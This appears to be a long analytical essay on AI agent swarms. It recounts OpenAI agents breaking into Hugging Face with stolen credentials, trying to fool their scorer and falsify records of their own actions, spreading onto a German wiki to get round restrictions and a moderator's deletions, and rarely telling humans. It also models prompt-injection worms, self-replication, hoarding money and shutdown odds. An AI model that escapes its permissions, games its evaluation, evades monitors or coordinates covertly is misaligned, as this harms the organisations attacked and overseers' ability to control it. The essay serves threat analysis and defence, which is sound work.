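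The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there that looked useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a flaw that let it read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it.

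That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own code on one of the servers. It and several other agents then divided the attack into parts and assigned agents to them. About 56 hours had passed since the first request for credentials.

No agent seems to have planned this sequence. Each step made sense to an agent that could read about the previous one. This counts against the premise that a strategy with many dependent steps needs a continuous mind, at least when every step produces an obvious result. A stolen password either works or doesn't, so the next agent didn't have to judge whether the previous one had succeeded.

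The group also changed direction within hours, because the agents were all reading the same board instead of passing the news from one to another. When 38148c found the flaw, about 20% of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it.

It's less clear that the agents changed direction wisely. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 had a direct assignment or a place in a division of labour. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and appeared to lose interest when agents found no connection.

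### How far their permissions grew

Each agent started with little more than a program to attack and the ability to install software. By 13 July, the group had gained access to the open internet, private databases and code at Hugging Face, and administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store. The premise that agents act only within their permissions held for every action, but it was a poor guide to what they could do by the end of the week. They kept finding new permissions, and one agent's discovery could immediately become available to hundreds.

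Shared access can also disappear for everyone at once. On 13 July, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and closed off its systems. Agents still using them got error messages, and one posted on the board that its access was gone.

Some agents also refused to use access they had. One found credentials for an email account and considered using it to email the owner of a restricted dataset. It asked the other agents on the board for consent, and 38148c, the agent that had found the flaw in Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the email because it considered it social engineering. The first agent obeyed. Agents hijacked by a rogue AI might also refuse particular steps, and their objections may be hard to predict.

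Agents very rarely considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that told anyone. Owners probably shouldn't rely on a hijacked agent, or an uninfected agent working beside it, to report what is happening.

But these agents didn't make much effort to hide from people either. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI's own account that software for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running it during these tests. The incident therefore shows what a large group of agents can do when nobody is watching closely. A parasite could expect such lax monitoring from some owners, but not all.

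### How much did working together help?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But in the period the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main goal. None of their three largest projects fully succeeded.

| Aim | How far the agents got | What they never managed |
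|---|---|---|
| Make impossible tasks possible | Built easier versions of many target programs | Getting the test to use them |
| Understand and fool the scorer | Learned part of the command that ran it | A general way to fool it |
| Change the record of their own actions | Falsified small parts of it in tests | Removing what it already contained |

The investigators also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. Some experiments required a group, such as those in which one agent's run had to end before another could learn anything. In other cases, the agents may have benefited only from making hundreds of attempts and sharing the one that worked. That is easier to arrange than a division of labour, and a rogue AI using hijacked agents could do it too.

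The group developed rules to stop agents from interfering with one another's work. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to wait before changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

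The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that its code had been replaced after it had asked everyone to leave the code alone, and it suspected a reckless or malicious agent. A parasite's hosts would probably have more trouble with rules like these, because many could check a shared store only when their owners' work allowed it.

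In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from the attack that AI systems coordinate better than humans and much faster. The speed is hard to dispute, since the agents built a working organisation in days. There is less support for the claim that they coordinate better, because there was no human team to compare them with and the agents spent so much effort on an imaginary obstacle. They were also nearly all copies of one model, so the attack provides little evidence about how well a mixed group would cooperate.

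At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. They included all 11 that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

This is weak evidence that the group couldn't survive without its coordinators, because many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue after the attack had produced little of use against the scorer. By 13 July a new coordinator was organising work, and that day agents gained the administrator credentials for the package store. OpenAI has since said that agents went on compromising its systems after 13 July. A group with a shared store can apparently find new coordinators, although nobody knows whether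 the new ones could have rebuilt an operation of the same size.

### The German wiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the first report on DseWiki, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September. Willison (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents seem to have been doing research tasks on the web with a time limit. OpenAI had apparently meant them only to read websites, but they found some that they could also edit.

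The agents began posting collections of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator removed the posts on 2 June, but activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had intervened, and resumed only briefly, on another topic, in early July.

CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* puts the total at about 18,000 posts, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 names. That is about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the Hugging Face board. The number of agents is uncertain, however. The investigators at OpenAI could match messages to transcripts and found that a name usually referred to one agent, but on DseWiki one agent might have used several names,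 or several agents might have shared one.

The agents mostly shared answers. This work is easy to divide, because one agent can use an answer that another looked up even if neither knows what the other is doing. If a task requires 20 figures and each agent has time to find only five, four agents can each post a different five, and any later agent can copy all 20. The wiki is a weak test of whether a long plan needs a continuous mind, because the agents could do well there without any plan that lasted longer than one task.

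The wiki is a better test of memory because an agent's answers stayed there for later agents after its own run ended. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet, and one posted directions on where to look if the original page was deleted. Måløy's Word payload couldn't have responded to a defence like this, because at least one agent had to notice the pattern, work out what would happen next, and leave instructions that others would understand.

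Outsiders could see these posts but not the reasoning behind them. An agent might have made a backup only to protect answers it still needed, which would require no long-term aim. Or it might have wanted to help later agents, which would suggest some concern for a project that outlasted its own task, as in the Hugging Face transcripts, where agents often wrote about helping their peers.

DseWiki also shows that an owner can misjudge what an agent's permissions allow. The agents had permission to read the web, which turned out to let them write on parts of it too. They used the wiki to tell one another about other ways around their restrictions, so when one agent found a gap, the rest could use it.

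Nobody has explained how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that OpenAI was training these agents, so knowledge of the site may have entered the model's weights and let later agents find it without being told. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it's true, the agents had a form of memory that a rogue AI using hijacked agents would normally lack. Its payload would have to tell the hijacked agents where the shared store was, and an owner who found the payload could then find the store.

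OpenAI has said little about the incident. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that a spokesperson wouldn't say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned of them, and said OpenAI had no chance to review the findings before publication. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged a wider investigation. CPO Magazine reports that the company was still reviewing the matter.

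Other people soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the agents had reached 12 more websites, and that some of the activity fell outside the period covered by the original report. Byrd told Fortune that the agents had tried many places and approaches. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding more sites.

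Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that improvised channels like these could help AI systems develop harmful goals of their own. The Hugging Face transcripts partly support this, because agents there took up projects, and even risked their own tasks, after reading what others had written. The DseWiki posts can't show whether the same thing happened there, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the agents would have done without those posts.

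The extra sites would have made the agents' notes harder to destroy, because a moderator who cleaned up one wiki would have left the others untouched. But an agent reading one site would have missed the answers on another unless it knew to look there. A parasite that spread its notes across sites to protect them would have the same problem.

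## Which goals are within reach, and which limit stops the rest

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company within days, but they never managed to pass their test by cheating. A parasitic AI would probably have similarly uneven results, because some of its goals would demand far more of its hosts than others. Deleting a folder takes one host and one session, while gaining lasting power over a government would take years of decisions, many of which nobody could check at the time.

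The table gives a rough judgement of what six goals require. The last column lists the limit that would probably stop a parasite first, if its hosts were like the agents of 2026.

| Goal | Intelligence | Permissions | Memory | Coordination | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft or deletion | Following an instruction | Access to the data and, for theft, a way to send it out | None | None | Permissions |
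| Mass spam or fraud | Writing a believable message | Sending messages and, for fraud, receiving money | The payload | Almost none | Number of hosts |
| Corrupting widely used software | Competent programming | Publishing a popular package | A little | Passing a review | Permissions |
| A months-long campaign against one organisation | Judging which findings are true and what to try next | Access that grows along the way | Findings, credentials and failed attempts | Sharing results and agreeing on the next step | Intelligence |
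| Steady accumulation of money and access | Finding income and new credentials | Accounts that can hold money | Passwords and keys that nobody else can read | Sharing the proceeds | Memory |
| Lasting power, or research that takes years | At least that of the best models | Legal authority or large amounts of computing | Years of reasons and know-how | Constant revision despite opposition | Coordination |

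### One host, one session

Theft or deletion needs little intelligence because the payload can specify the step. The closest real case is the Nx compromise, in which ordinary malware prompted victims' AI assistants to look for sensitive files. In experiments, payloads have caused agents to delete files without any malware on the machine.

Agents may resist instructions to steal more than instructions to delete. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to evolve a payload that would steal secrets. It never spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. Their deletion payload spread on both models, partly because it made the deletion look like routine tidying. Another payload told agents to install unknown software, but some read the installation script first and didn't run it as instructed.

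A host that obeys completely still can't steal a file it can't open, so permissions are the first limit on this goal.

### Spam, fraud and borrowed audiences

Spam requires more hosts but hardly any more reasoning. Suppose a thousand hosts each send 200 messages a day, and one recipient in a thousand loses $100. Victims would lose $20,000 a day, even if no host had any information about the others. Collecting the money would be harder, because the parasite would need an account that its victims could pay into.

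The closest cases are the Morris II worm, which sent spam in tests, and the campaigns on Moltbook. Those campaigns faded when a few accounts stopped posting. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily flood a site like Moltbook with automated posts than persuade other people's agents to write them.

A flaw in a shared service could give a rogue AI many hosts at once. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that anyone on the internet could read and write to Moltbook's central database. The database exposed access keys for 1.5 million agents, and researchers from Wiz confirmed that they could change live posts. An attacker could have shown a payload to many agents without needing it to spread from one agent to another. If one in a thousand had obeyed, the attacker would have gained 1,500 hosts. However, the same researchers found that much of the network was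 people running fleets of bots, and the database held only about 35,000 email addresses, so there were probably far fewer owners than agents.

Other AI tools could also give an attacker wide reach. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026) reports that hackers could use nine popular tools to assemble massive botnets, networks of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. A botnet does harm mainly through its size, and the machines in it don't need to understand its purpose.

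### Software that other people install

A parasite that corrupted a popular software package would need very few hosts, because the package's users would spread the damage by installing it. Current coding agents program well enough to do this, but few of them can publish a package that millions of people use.

The Nx compromise is again the closest real case, although a human attacker carried it out. In experiments, agents have done parts of the same job. One of OpenAI's simulated agents removed a security scan from a build script, and one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' payloads secretly added a label to other people's code. A payload that can add a harmless label can probably add something harmful, if the model doesn't refuse.

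Requiring a second person's approval might stop the change. But in the project where 30 agents maintained a program through a shared board, one reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for a revision.

### Damage adds up, but plans multiply

These three goals are within reach of a large enough parasite because the acts of damage don't depend on one another. If a thousand hosts each have a 60% chance of deleting a folder, they will delete about 600 folders. But if a plan needs ten steps to succeed, and each has a 60% chance, it will work about 0.6% of the time. More hosts would delete more folders, but they would help the plan only if they could check its steps and retry the ones that failed.

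A rogue AI could therefore do serious harm even if its capacity for strategy is limited. Harm that happens all at once can even be worse than the same harm spread over time. If 600 companies lost their records in different months, each could hire specialists to recover them. If they all lost their records on the same morning, most would have to wait. In Matsuoka's scenario of dormant instructions, the destruction would be simultaneous.

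Damage can also ruin a longer plan by alerting the victims. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, compares a worm that publishes all its stolen data at once with one that quietly uses a few stolen passwords. He expects victims to notice the first within hours and start changing their passwords, while the second might go unnoticed for months. The quiet version takes more coordination, because a mistake on a single host could alert everyone.

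### A campaign with people in charge

The closest case to a months-long campaign is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

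Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The operators' software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude could therefore do its part without seeing the whole plan, as hijacked agents might. But the software kept track of the attack, combined results from many sessions and decided when to move to the next phase.

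Forgetting between sessions caused little trouble because Claude recorded its findings in text files, so a campaign could resume days later or pass to a different operator. A parasite could probably keep such files too. Matsuoka notes that the payload in the AgentWorm experiments survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence.

People chose the targets and made the most important decisions. They approved the step from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person reviewed the results in five to twenty minutes.

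Those few minutes mattered because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported having credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A parasite would have no operators to check its hosts' judgements. If a campaign relied on 20 judgements, such as whether a target was worth another month of work, and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, all 20 would be right only about 12% of the time. The parasite could survive some mistakes, however.

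Newer models may make things up less often than the 2025 models that GTG-1002 used. The agents in the Hugging Face attack carried out a similar sequence of steps without a person approving each one, but they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Poor judgement therefore still seems to be the first thing that would limit a long campaign, even when agents can carry out every technical step.

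GTG-1002's operators also controlled their own accounts and software, whereas a parasite's hosts would have owners who could interrupt them at any time.

### Keeping what it gains

Money would let a rogue AI rent servers and pay for its own inference. The LessWrong post *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses how agents could earn it. It concerns agents like OpenClaw that copy their own defining files, about 50 kilobytes of text, to a new server and start another copy there. Like the rogue AI considered here, such an agent has no weights of its own, but it runs its own software instead of hijacking someone else's agent.

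The post lists experiments in which agents trade on prediction markets, do small paid jobs or issue cryptocurrencies. Many fail and some succeed, although it is hard to tell real successes from advertising. Agents could also run scams or ask for donations. According to the post, they are likely to compete well with humans at any task they can do because they can accept very low pay.

A parasite would have trouble saving the money, because anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it. As with a key for signing notes, giving the key to every host would expose it to any owner who looked, and giving it to only one host would risk losing it. The parasite could split the key among several hosts, but then it could spend the money only if enough of them stayed infected and cooperated.

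Stolen access has the same weakness, and it also expires. Suppose that each week a parasite gains ten credentials and loses 20% of those it holds, as owners change passwords and revoke keys. Its collection would level off at about 50, where weekly losses would equal gains. The collection could keep growing only if the parasite gained credentials faster as it held more, for example because each one led to others.

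Nobody has documented a rogue AI that kept building up money or access through hijacked agents for months. The closest documented case is the Hugging Face attack, which lasted only days before the agents lost some of their access.

### Power and projects that last for years

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another forum post, describes how an AI might gain lasting power without force. It would win broad human support, take over institutions and gradually change a society's values, until people no longer wanted the restrictions they had placed on it.

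The post assumes an AI that plans far ahead and understands people deeply. A parasite might find hosts that understand people well, but it would still have to keep them all working toward the same goal for years. A movement that drifted as far as the ideologies in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain of agents might change society without advancing the parasite's goal.

Human institutions pursue aims for longer than any member's career, and their members can meet, check who is speaking for the institution and appeal to its written rules in public. A rogue AI's hijacked agents, however, would have to settle their disagreements through notes that an opponent could read, delete or forge. Coordination therefore looks like the first limit, although the rogue AI would probably also lack the necessary authority.

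A years-long research project needs less cooperation from the public, but often no test can show whether this year's work will matter in three years. The closest case is Carlini's C compiler, which agents built in two weeks with a published standard to follow and tests that a human expert kept improving. No case in this evidence comes close to lasting power over an institution.

### When a provider cuts the hosts off

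Most capable agents depend on models run by a few companies, which limits how long a rogue AI could last by hijacking them. Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* (2026) pointed out in February that OpenClaw ran mainly on models hosted by Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the two companies a kill switch.

If providers had a 10% chance each week of finding and stopping a parasite, a one-day attack would nearly always finish. A six-month campaign would have about a 6% chance of finishing, and a three-year project would have less than one chance in ten million. The real risk would depend on how conspicuous the parasite was, but the longest plans would always be the most likely to be stopped.

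Providers can end an outbreak without protecting every agent. If each infected agent would otherwise infect *R* others on average, and providers protect a share *s* of all agents, each will infect only *R*(1 − *s*) others on average, assuming that infections spread at random. The outbreak shrinks once *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*, which is just over 9% of agents if *R* is 1.1 and two-thirds if *R* is 3.

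A provider can act quickly against accounts that belong to attackers. During its ten-day investigation of GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them. But a parasite's hosts belong to ordinary customers, so banning them would also stop the legitimate work that their agents do. A provider would probably prefer to block requests that contain the payload, or train its models to refuse it.

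Such repairs can be much slower than a ban. Joos reports that Microsoft still had no working fix for Copilot for Word when Måløy went public, almost five months after he told the company what was wrong. A provider facing a real parasite might first have to find the payload among very many ordinary requests.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes three further ways to stop an agent: its hosting company can shut down the server, financial companies can cut off its money, and defenders can exploit flaws in its software. The first two work best against an agent with its own server and accounts. A parasite uses the servers and budgets of the agents it hijacks, so defenders would need many separate owners to cooperate.

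A shutdown may not be permanent either. The post gives the example of Emotet, malware that was spreading again within a year after police in eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests in 2021. A parasite's payload could remain in old documents after a provider had blocked it, and become active again if an agent's owner switched to another company's model.

Providers will lose some of this control if more owners run open-weight models on their own machines. *Personality Self-Replicators* argued in March 2026 that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, but that open-weight models would probably catch up.

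A parasite could also try to install a model of its own. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes tests by Palisade Research in which agents broke into a computer and started a working copy of a model there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. An agent that succeeded outside the laboratory would escape the provider's kill switch, but it might have to run on a weaker model than before.

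### How much harm do people expect?

Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited" threat, and found them expensive to create and unreliable across different models. A harmful payload also has to get past much of the training that protects models against other attempts to make them misbehave, and a short warning can stop it from spreading. In many cases an attacker doesn't need a payload that spreads. The agents in a coding team often share one machine, so taking over a single agent is enough to reach that machine.

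They expect self-spreading payloads to become more useful as companies give agents specialised roles, because an attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach one with a valuable permission. Once a large share of the agents carried the payload, owners would have to reset most of them at about the same time, or those still infected could reinfect the ones that had been reset.

*Personality Self-Replicators* also expects limited harm. It compares the agents it describes to computer viruses, which waste people's time and money and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. It considers an AI that can copy its own weights far more dangerous, because a model that can do that might also be able to take power.

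In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport thinks that talk of "swarms" makes agents sound more mysterious than they are. He explains that each agent is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step. This accurately describes a harness, but we can't judge from it how much harm agents can do, since the ones that broke into Hugging Face also fit the description.

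Some people worry about damage without expecting much strategy. Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, compares OpenClaw to AutoGPT, a 2023 agent that got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, but he still calls OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen". Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote during the excitement over Moltbook that he didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet" was coming, but he was certain that a security nightmare at scale was.

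Miessler expects serious harm and thinks the first big AI hack could be a prompt injection worm. In his scenario, a criminal group or government spends months collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's agents. It waits until most people have an AI reading their messages, then sends out injections no defender has seen. Each infected agent sends its owner's data to the attacker and forwards the payload to the owner's contacts. Miessler thinks open-weight models could match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027, and that defences will struggle against attackers who use such models without restrictions.

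Miessler's worm would need no strategy after its release, so a limit on long plans would hardly affect it. He differs from Papadopoulos and colleagues mainly on whether defences will keep most payloads from working. A worm's growth depends on the number of agents each host reaches, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. Miessler expects the number of reachable agents to rise quickly and injections to keep getting through. The Mind Viruses experiments suggest that a good warning can bring the chance of infection close to zero.

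Warnings worked less well in other experiments. In the AgentWorm study, even the most specific warning added to agents' instructions reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, Matsuoka reports. At 37%, a payload would keep spreading if each host met three new agents. The two studies used different models and payloads, and some of AgentWorm's infections came through add-on skills instead of conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

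Email could make even a low success rate dangerous. OpenAI's stronger set of injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 3.8% of the time. A worm that succeeded as often would grow if each host forwarded it to at least 27 contacts whose agents read their mail. At the 0.05% that OpenAI measured for GPT-Red's direct injections, each host would need to reach more than 2,000. A real worm would probably need more contacts in either case, because an agent that obeys an injection may still fail to copy it.

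OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce injections, which would lower the chance of each infection. Cross reports that outside commentators also want companies to restrict which agents can write files or send messages, which would lower the number of agents each host can reach. If these measures halved both the chance of infection and the number of reachable agents, a worm that had infected three new agents per host would infect 0.75, and the outbreak would die out.
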